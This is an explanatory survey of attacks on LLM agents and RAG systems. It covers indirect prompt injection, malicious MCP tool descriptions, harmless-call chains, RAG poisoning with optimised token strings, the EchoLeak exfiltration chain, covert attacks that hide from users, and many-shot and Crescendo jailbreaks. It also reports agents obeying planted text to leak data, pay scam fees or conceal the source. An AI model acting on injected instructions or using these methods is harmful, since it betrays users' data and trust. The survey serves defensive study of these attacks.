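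Guo and colleagues had agents read the sources for workplace tasks in all 24 possible orders. Across 1,440 tests, attack success varied little with how early the agent read the manipulated text. This counts against Rashidi's idea that models settle into a task, but attacks in these tasks rarely worked anyway (2% to 6% of the time for GPT-5.4), so any effect of order would be hard to detect.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when the agent could encounter the manipulated text earlier in tasks that averaged 15.56 steps. But the success rate covers every run, including any that ended before the agent reached the text, so later attacks may have succeeded less often because agents were less likely to reach them.

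In both studies, injections worked better near the end of a single tool result. In Guo's tool-use tasks, injections against GPT-4o succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start of a source and 51.2% at the end. Mou and colleagues also found that injections succeeded much more often in free-form text than in structured formats such as JSON, which label each field. They suspect that the labels help the model identify where data begins and ends.

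A failed attack usually leaves no warning. When GPT-5.4 read an injection in Guo's tool-use tasks and didn't carry it out, it ignored the text 67% of the time and openly rejected it 33% of the time. In the same situation, GPT-4o openly rejected the injection 0.7% of the time. A user who sees no refusals can't conclude that there were no attacks.

### Manipulation before any call

A tool can influence the model even if the agent never calls it. Once a user connects a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, its list of tool names and descriptions, which the server's operator supplies, becomes part of the model's instructions.

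Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested attacks by such an operator at three stages: planning, when the model chooses a tool from the list; invocation, when it fills in the parameters; and response handling, when it reads what the tool returns. They altered 304 working tools to make 405 malicious ones, and combined these with 65 user tasks and six attack goals to make 2,000 attack instances. The tools really ran, and the researchers then checked the files and processes to see whether the attack had worked.

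The table gives the attack success rate per instance for seven of the twelve attack types, averaged over ten models.

| Manipulation | Stage | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool's description | Planning | 20.2% | 0% to 66.9% |
| Parameter asking for information the tool doesn't need | Invocation | 76.5% | 36.3% to 98.8% |
| Result worded as a message from the user | Response | 45.7% | 0.3% to 91.8% |
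| Result worded as an error with instructions for fixing it | Response | 39.2% | 1.3% to 85.3% |
| Instruction in a document that an honest tool fetches | Response | 20.0% | 0% to 75.0% |
| Name resembling a genuine tool's, then a false error | Planning and response | 14.6% | 0% to 35.0% |
| Description that advertises the tool, then a false error | Planning and response | 30.4% | 1.3% to 62.5% |

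The average over all twelve types was 40.35%. The highest figure in the table measures compliance more than harm. In the published example, the unnecessary parameter is for the language model's name, which is hardly sensitive. The same behavior would be serious if the parameter were for a password and the model had one in its context.

In the last two rows, the first factor also depends on the agent choosing the malicious tool over a genuine one, because it must do so before it can read the false error. When there was no genuine alternative, the false error worked 39.2% of the time. If it works equally well once the agent has picked the malicious tool over a genuine one, agents chose the malicious tool about 37% of the time when it had a similar name and about 77% when it used advertising. These figures are rough because the tests used different numbers of instances and some models don't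 fit the pattern.

GPT-5 resisted some kinds of manipulated input much better than others. It almost never obeyed a tool result worded as a user's message (0.3%) or as an error (1.3%), but it followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.9% of the time, possibly because descriptions arrive with the developer's instructions, which models learn to rank above tool results. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, following instructions in descriptions 2.6% of the time and false user messages 91.8% of the time. A test limited to false user messages and false errors would make GPT-5 look nearly immune, although instructions in a fetched document succeeded against it 30% of the time.

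Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because a model must also use tools well to carry out an attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this conclusion. It completed the most user tasks under attack (86%) and had the highest average attack success rate (61%). GPT-5 doesn't fit well, since it completed 84% of the tasks but had an attack success rate of 37%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date for current products, but the separate routes into the context still exist.

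They also tried a classifier trained to spot risky tool use. It lowered the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 57% to 49%. Blocking a suspicious parameter can make the tool call fail, which also stops the user's task.

### Harmless calls that combine into harm

A series of ordinary calls can do damage, just as a single bad call can. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive holds a copy. Finally, the user asks it to clear out old archives, and the agent deletes the only remaining copy. Each request is common, and the last one is dangerous only because of the first two.

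Li and colleagues built 483 cases of this kind automatically. One model planned a sequence of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. Another ran each call in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. A third wrote plausible user requests leading to the earlier calls. The tested agent received these requests and the earlier calls as conversation history. An attacking model then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

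The attack succeeded in an average of 91.2% of cases across eight agents, from 77.8% for Magistral-Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. The agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases at any turn. The earlier steps accounted for only part of this success. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the final harmful action succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain.

The setting favoured the attacker, who knew what data and tools the agent had and could supply an invented history. In another test, on 32 tasks with real tools, the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions. Chains succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of attempts there, compared with 12.5% for improvised requests. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, and Li and colleagues say other models and people should check its judgments.

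In STAC, the attacker is the user, perhaps someone who has taken over an account. Li and colleagues left injection through tool results for later work, but their result still matters for the third factor because it shows that a system can't always judge harm one call at a time. Considering the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem either. When they told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of everything before it, the attack success rate fell from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first turn but was back up to 86.7% by the third.

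A chain can also start from a web page. Yang and colleagues first tested whether a page could redirect a chatbot running on ChatGPT 5.3 when the user had asked for a summary. They wrote the page so that the user's request and the page's opening text would together look like an example for the model to imitate. This worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), while an older technique, which makes the original task look finished, worked in 4 of 136 (3%).

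They then tried a complete leak on ChatGPT 5.2, using an invented birthday that they assumed the chatbot had in its memory. Their server log recorded three requests in five seconds, and the tool handled each one as an ordinary page read. The first fetched the page the user wanted summarised, and the second fetched a page with further instructions. The third included the birthday in the web address, so whoever ran the server received it.

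Yang and colleagues showed that the leak could happen, but they did not measure how often the full chain succeeds. The 72% covers only the first stage, in Korean, with a user request that they had predicted. They noticed that small changes of tone affected the outcome, and a real attack would also depend on the jailbreak used in the second stage.

### The lethal trifecta

What made the birthday leak possible was the combination of things the chatbot could do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three ingredients that together let an attacker steal data:

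- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

The chatbot had a birthday in its memory, read a stranger's page and could request any web address, all of which are ordinary features. Data theft requires both private data and a way to send it to the attacker, so removing either one makes the third factor in the product zero, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Removing the untrusted content, here the stranger's page, makes the first factor zero.

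Users can easily assemble the combination by accident. An assistant connected to an email account can read private data and untrusted messages, and if it can also send mail, it has the outward channel. Even an image that loads from a web address, or a link for the user to click, can carry data out. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Two tools may each be safe alone but complete the combination when a user connects both. Companies have usually fixed reported leaks by closing the outward channel in their own product, but no company controls a combination that a user assembles.

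Sometimes one tool is enough for an attacker to get private data. Willison describes a server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public issue reports and private projects and publish proposed changes. Anyone could file an issue asking for private material, and an agent using the server could post that material where the attacker would see it.

Willison later highlighted an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. An online software setup guide contained instructions in tiny type. These instructions led the Gemini model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then send them to the attacker's site through a second agent that controlled a browser.

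Known attacks have also grown longer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges incidents by date and divides each into stages, such as gaining access, moving to other systems and extracting data. Early incidents had two or three stages, and recent ones have up to five. Some of this growth may reflect what researchers choose to demonstrate, but agents also now have more tools that can be used to continue an attack.

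The trifecta covers only data theft. An instruction to delete files or pay a false invoice can do harm without revealing private data, so an agent that lacks one of the three ingredients may still be dangerous. Designers have written rules that withhold one of the ingredients, with some additions to cover actions like these.

### Whether the user could notice

A user who spots an unwanted payment quickly may be able to reverse it, which lowers the third factor. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore divides successful attacks into overt ones, which the agent's final reply reveals, and covert ones, which the reply doesn't mention. The usual attack success rate is the sum of the overt and covert rates.

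Lee and colleagues analysed 2,087 successful attacks on four models. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent finished straight after the attacker's task. In 68% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task before replying. They explain this difference by the agents' tendency to describe mostly whatever they did last in their final reply.

They tested the explanation by taking existing attacks and adding text that sent the agent back to the user's request. This raised the covert success rate for every attack and model they tried, by up to 23.7 percentage points. It also made the attacks succeed more often overall, so the gain didn't come only from better concealment.

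Then they built an attack around the same idea and ran it on 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks, without defences.

| Model | Attack success rate per pair | Covert success rate per pair | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

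An older attack succeeded almost as often on Llama, at 32.1%, but only 2.6% of pairs ended covertly. The two attacks would look about equal by the usual measure, although the user could have noticed nearly all of the older attack's successes and barely a quarter of the newer one's.

GPT-4o decided which replies revealed the attack, and Lee and colleagues compared its judgements with people's for only some of the conditions. The models are older, and each test ended after one reply. In a longer conversation, the user might discover the problem later. The study also considered only the final reply. In the inbox example, that reply could truthfully announce a meeting on Thursday without mentioning the extra guest, but a user who opened the calendar entry would see the extra guest's address.

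## How planted documents reach the model and change its answers

So far the inbox assistant has read every email, because its user asked for a summary of one morning's mail. Suppose the user now asks for the deadline for travel claims, and the answer is somewhere in ten years of stored messages, which is far too much text for a context window. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents that match the question and gives them to the model to answer from. Chatbots that search the web and company assistants that answer from internal files work in much the same way. Because the model reads only the fetched documents, the chance that it reads a text a stranger has planted in the collection is no longer close to 1.

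### How retrieval picks passages

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the process in a notation that also shows where an attacker can interfere:

1. Software splits the documents into passages. For a chatbot based on Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cut every article into pieces of 100 words, which gave about 21 million passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage *T* into a vector, f_T(*T*), which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
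3. When a question *Q* arrives, the same model or a companion model turns it into a vector too, f_Q(*Q*).
4. The software scores every passage by how well the two vectors match. A common score is the cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.
5. The *k* passages with the highest scores go into the model's context with the question, and the model writes an answer. A typical *k* is 5.

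A high score means only that a passage resembles the question. None of these steps checks who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Let D be the collection, Γ the planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the *k* passages that the software retrieves from both together. The attacker wants the model to answer question *Q* with a false answer *R*. According to Zou and colleagues, a planted text *P* should meet two conditions:

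- **Retrieval:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ), so *P* is among the *k* passages.
- **Generation:** LLM(Q; P) = R, so the model gives the false answer when *P* is the only passage it has.

The generation condition is a proxy for the attacker's actual goal, which is to make the model give the false answer even when genuine passages appear beside the planted one. The conditions can also conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it closely but gives no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to resemble the question and one to state the falsehood.

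They tested this on 100 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They planted five texts per question. The simulated attacker couldn't see the collection and couldn't query the retriever or the answering model. The table gives the share of planted texts retrieved, then the attack success rate per question, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model.

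| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only resembles the question | 100%, then 3% | 100%, then 6% | 100%, then 2% |
| Only states the falsehood | 48%, then 69% | 99%, then 100% | 36%, then 57% |
| Does both | 96%, then 97% | 100%, then 99% | 89%, then 91% |
| Instructs the model to give the false answer | 73%, then 62% | 99%, then 93% | 75%, then 71% |

Across eight models, the version of the attack that does both succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions. A large collection gave little protection. The attack still worked on at least 94% of questions put to the Wikipedia chatbot, which had a collection of 21 million passages.

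These figures are high partly because the attacker had planted five passages and the software retrieved only five, so the model usually saw almost nothing else. When the software retrieved more, genuine passages filled the remaining places and the success rate fell. The attack also succeeded less often, on 52% to 72% of questions, against an agent that chose its own searches.

### Getting a single text retrieved

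In a harder test, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* allowed only one planted text per question, in 11 collections of up to 8.8 million documents. The text was a command to answer "Yes" whatever the question. Without help getting retrieved, it never appeared among the top five passages in any collection. Many earlier tests of indirect prompt injection assumed that the text was already in the context, so they couldn't show whether the attack would work in a large collection.

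The command failed because it was unrelated to the questions. A falsehood about travel claims resembles a question about travel claims, which may be why roughly half of Zou's plain falsehoods were retrieved from Natural Questions without any help.

Chang and colleagues then added a short string of tokens to the command, using an automated search to choose tokens that made the text more similar to the question. The search needs access to the embedding model but not to its inner workings, and it cost $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models. With strings of 5 to 10 tokens, the planted text reached the top five for nearly every question in seven of the collections. On MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it took about 15 tokens to reach the top five for more than 80% of questions.

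The relevance of the documents in a collection affected whether the attack succeeded, but their number made no visible difference. On MS-MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A collection with many good answers to a question is therefore harder to attack than one with few.

An attacker must also guess what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. A string built with a small Qwen model got the planted text retrieved for only 10% of questions when the system used OpenAI's embeddings. Strings built with OpenAI's embeddings were more successful across models, averaging 74% across those tested. A reliable attack probably still requires knowing or guessing the embedding model.

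The planted command usually worked once it was retrieved. In one test, a user asked a team of agents running on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common subject. In about 80% of trials, a single planted email led the agents to run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

Planting one false text works less often than planting five. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question in an attack on Llama 2 7B, which succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions. When Chang and colleagues repeated the attack on the same model with one text, it succeeded on 58%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

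### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

A planted instruction might tell the model to ignore the other passages, and the model may obey because it separates instructions from data imperfectly. A planted falsehood might state that the deadline for travel claims is 30 June when it is 31 March. A filter that looks for commands won't catch this, because it contains none. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could give the wrong date, because retrieval is meant to make the model use what the passages say.

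Zou and colleagues also tested a filter based on perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It worked poorly because GPT-4 had written the falsehoods, and they read as naturally as honest passages. Removing duplicate texts had no effect. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%.

Once the model reads it, a planted instruction often changes the answer more reliably than a planted falsehood. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested each by putting one planted passage among ten. With Llama 2 7B, the instruction succeeded on 93% of Natural Questions items and the falsehood on 38%. Falsehoods succeeded more often on Natural Questions in Zou's table, but the retriever there missed more than a quarter of the instructions, and falsehoods could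 fill all five retrieved passages.

Planted falsehoods succeeded much more often on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, than on Natural Questions. With Llama 2, they succeeded on 76% of RealtimeQA questions. With Mistral 7B, they succeeded on 80%, compared with 37% for Natural Questions. Without any passages, Mistral could answer 30% of the Natural Questions items but only 8% of those in RealtimeQA. This suggests that a model is easier to mislead about things it hasn't learned, although the genuine passages may also have been less helpful for one set than the other.

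Researchers test this more directly by deliberately contradicting what a model learned in training. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) describes how they first record the model's answer to a question, then ask again with a passage that contradicts that answer. The study calls it stubbornness if the model keeps its answer and persuasion if the model changes it.

ConflictBank, by Su and colleagues, is probably the largest such test, with more than half a million pairs of claims and evidence. *MillStone* (2025) summarises its findings as showing that models were highly receptive to outside evidence, though they were more likely to follow evidence that agreed with what they had learned. Plausible conflicts close to what the models had learned disrupted their answers more than blatant errors did. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family, and tended to follow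 whichever evidence came later.

These results suggest that a planted email that moves the deadline by three months is more dangerous than one that abolishes travel claims. The model has also never learned this company's deadline, so it can only compare the email with the other passages.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, asks the model to answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers with an ordinary program outside the model. A planted passage can't make the model ignore the others, because the model sees only one passage at a time. It can corrupt only one answer, whether it contains a command or a falsehood.

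If the top ten passages all give the deadline as 31 March, each planted passage that gives 30 June pushes one of them out.

| Planted passages | Votes for 31 March | Votes for 30 June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 31 March |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 31 March |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 30 June |

Real passages rarely agree this neatly. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of planted ones. Suppose two passages are planted and eight are honest. Of the honest ones, five say 31 March, one outdated email says 30 June and two don't mention a date. The lead is four, so the attacker can only narrow the vote to 5–3. If only three honest passages said 31 March, the lead would be two and the attacker could tie the vote at 3–3.

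This guarantee covers any text an attacker might write, but only if the attacker controls a limited number of the passages. In Zou's experiment, nearly all five passages were planted, so a vote would have confirmed the false answer.

Voting works when the possible answers are fixed, but in free text "31 March" and "the end of March" would count as different votes. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and asks the model to write a reply from the common keywords alone. The other adds up the probabilities the model assigns to the next token given each passage. Each probability is at most 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

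When one of ten passages was planted, Xiang and colleagues' system could guarantee a correct answer for 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions they tried and 26% to 38% of the questions with short free-text answers. It could guarantee none when half the passages were planted. The system did better against actual attacks than the guarantees required, with attacks succeeding on at most 15% of questions. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

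Answering from each passage separately works poorly when a question needs several passages together. If the user asks whether a colleague filed a claim on time, one email may contain the deadline and another the filing date. The model can't answer from either email alone, so it may say it doesn't know for all ten passages. Long answers also get worse. When Mistral wrote short biographies, its average quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on how RobustRAG combined the text.

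Passages can instead go to the model in small groups, but this weakens the guarantee. Ten passages split into groups of three make four groups, the last with only one passage. One planted passage then corrupts a quarter of the votes, and two in different groups can corrupt half. The two emails about the claim also have to be in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and answering each separately, but they leave this for future work.

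### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot is an assistant that answers from an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection doesn't flag it.
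2. The employee later asks Copilot about something internal. Retrieval brings up the outsider's email, which enters the context beside the company's own documents.
3. The model follows the email and puts sensitive details from its context into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter doesn't recognise one of the ways to write them. The email also asks Copilot not to mention it, which hides the source from the employee.
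4. The address is marked as that of an image, so the employee's app tries to load it as soon as the answer appears. Nobody has to click.
5. The app loads images only from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch other addresses on request, and the image request goes through it to the outsider's server, carrying the data.

Microsoft had safeguards at several points in this chain, but each stopped the usual form of the attack and missed a variant. The attack also combined the three parts of the lethal trifecta described earlier, which are private files, a stranger's text and a way to send data out. If the app had not loaded outside images, the data would have stayed in the answer unless the employee clicked a link.

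Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Both made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production system, but researchers did the extracting, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the model's context. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some cases. Excluding these messages keeps out planted text, but it also keeps out legitimate emails from clients and suppliers, which an employee may well need in the answer.

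### What is on live web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can reach agents that search the web without access to a company's files. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for 3,963 known injection phrases in 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After reviewing the matches to remove articles that only discussed prompt injection, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. The true number is higher, because the search missed unfamiliar wordings and most languages other than English.

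With other sources added, the study covers 15,387 injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and the headers a server sends with the page. Many of the rest used tricks like tiny or invisible type.

Most had little to do with theft. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, tried to make an AI system produce garbage or otherwise malfunction. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated collection, and 3,096 tried to expose bots by making them reveal themselves. There were 1,521 attempts to promote a product, source or person, and 13 to extract secrets. (Some injections had more than one aim.)

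Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these injections on 13 models asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Small models did worst, following the injection in 8.0% of plain-text trials. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, which probably makes the passage look more like ordinary content.

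Errors complicate those rates. The model produced one in about a quarter of the trials with complete responses, often because the page was too long for its context window. The plain-text rate may also understate how often models obey text they actually read, because an injection in a header reaches the model only in the complete response. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

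Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots and found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious injections were unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reports only the relative increase, which could reflect a small number of pages. Neither study covers most social media, where Google says people have also seen injections.

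Some live pages do aim at fraud. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake shop for "military glasses". The page contained hidden text telling any AI ad reviewer that the advertisement had already been approved. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had fooled a deployed ad checker. The article opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a crude filter for instructions would flag that note as well as the fraudulent text.

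*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler tested an agent with 26 models, and it made the payment with four of them.

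The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and claimed to be the authoritative version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

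## How earlier turns in a conversation change later answers

The user of the inbox assistant will rarely put a whole request into one message. They might ask it to arrange a meeting with the colleague, then add in separate messages that it should last an hour, that a third person has to come, and that mornings don't work. By then the assistant may already have proposed half an hour at nine o'clock. That proposal stays in the context and can make later answers worse, even when nobody is trying to mislead the assistant. Someone who does want to mislead it can choose each message for its effect on later replies.

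Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of jailbreaks that take several messages, write the model's reply at turn *t* as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

A model's answer depends on both the user's latest message, qₜ, and the history, Hₜ₋₁, which contains every earlier message and reply. The same message can get a refusal after one history and a full answer after another. A filter that reads only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases.

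### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a request arrives bit by bit in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, with the general aim in the first piece and one added detail in each later piece. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. They ran everything ten times on each of 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

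These are the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested:

| Task | Original request, one message | Pieces listed in one message | Pieces spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
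| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is the control, in which the pieces of each request were listed in one message. Across all 15 models, this preserved 95.1% of the original score, so splitting the request lost little information. Spreading the pieces over several turns cut scores by an average of 39%. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into just two pieces, sent in separate turns, was enough to lower scores.

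A model could make several attempts, and the conversation stopped at the first correct one, which made the test more lenient. However, the test was harsher than typical use because few people give a request one detail at a time.

Laban and colleagues also measured aptitude and unreliability separately. For each instruction, a model's aptitude is its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. If a model's good runs stay at 90 while its bad runs fall from 80 to 30, its aptitude is still 90 but its unreliability rises from 10 to 60. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from runs that scored poorly on tasks the model could do.

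Those runs tended to go wrong early. The models answered before they had the details, filled the gaps with guesses, and based later answers on those guesses. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

One remedy was to add a final message listing everything the user had said. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. The final message was essentially the same in both cases, so the earlier turns seem to have lowered the score by about 14 points. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one with a full request than to keep correcting the old one.

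Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misunderstand what the user means and that they do not lack ability. Laban's control supports at least the claim about ability. Training can also recover much of the lost performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer a request that arrives in pieces as they would answer the whole request, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

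Newer models still show the effect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The effect looks smaller when models can retrieve documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), splitting the question raised the unreliability of ten such models by 5.1 to 7.8 points, but the best runs stayed almost as good as before.

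In two other tests, models scored lower on follow-ups than on opening questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' conversations, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 by the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But follow-ups may just be harder, and the judge in *ToolTurns* didn't receive the evidence from earlier tool calls, so it could have marked down answers that correctly reused that evidence. Laban's design provides better evidence because it keeps the task the same.

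### When the context contains the model's own errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that gives models all the information they need in a dictionary, which assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps right in a row with probability pᵗ. Half of all runs are still error-free after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 when *p* is 0.999, so a small improvement per step allows a much longer task.

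Real models did worse than this because *p* fell over successive turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make the next turn count as an error.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call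 this effect self-conditioning, meaning that wrong sums in the context make another wrong sum more likely.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. Clusters of difficult steps could produce the same pattern, but the invented histories rule out that explanation because only the number of wrong earlier answers changed.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, and their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped models that answered without reasoning first, but asking them to check their work didn't fully prevent earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

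This seems to conflict with Laban's finding that reasoning models got lost just as much as other models. The difference is probably that a model can ignore its old answers and recalculate a running total from the user's words. A half-finished request doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer, so a model that answers anyway has to guess.

### Gradual escalation and many examples

An attacker can exploit this dependence on history. Crescendo, a jailbreak that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024, starts with harmless questions about a subject and moves towards a forbidden request in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. By the time the request is explicit, the context contains a cooperative conversation in which the model has already supplied much of the background.

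Another attack from 2024 uses an invented conversation history. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. In an example from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues used this ability to try to get around refusals. They wrote a long dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, added the question they wanted answered, and sent it all as a single input.

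On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The relationship followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n⁻ᵅ + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, *n* is the number of examples, and E is the average over many questions. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly examples make it more likely, and K limits how likely it can become, however many examples are added.

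Suppose, for illustration, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With 16 examples, the right-hand side is 8 / √16 = 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Now suppose that safety training doubles C to 16 but leaves α unchanged.

| Examples | Probability before training (C = 8) | Probability after training (C = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
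| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

The training moved every figure down one row, so the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. Anyone testing with only one example would wrongly conclude that the training had solved the problem.

Anil and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Ordinary safety training and training on the attack itself both raised the starting point but barely changed α. Larger models learned faster from examples and so were more vulnerable. Performance on harmless tasks also followed power laws, which suggests that the attack relies on the same ability that lets users teach a model by example, and that it would be difficult to remove the vulnerability without damaging that ability.

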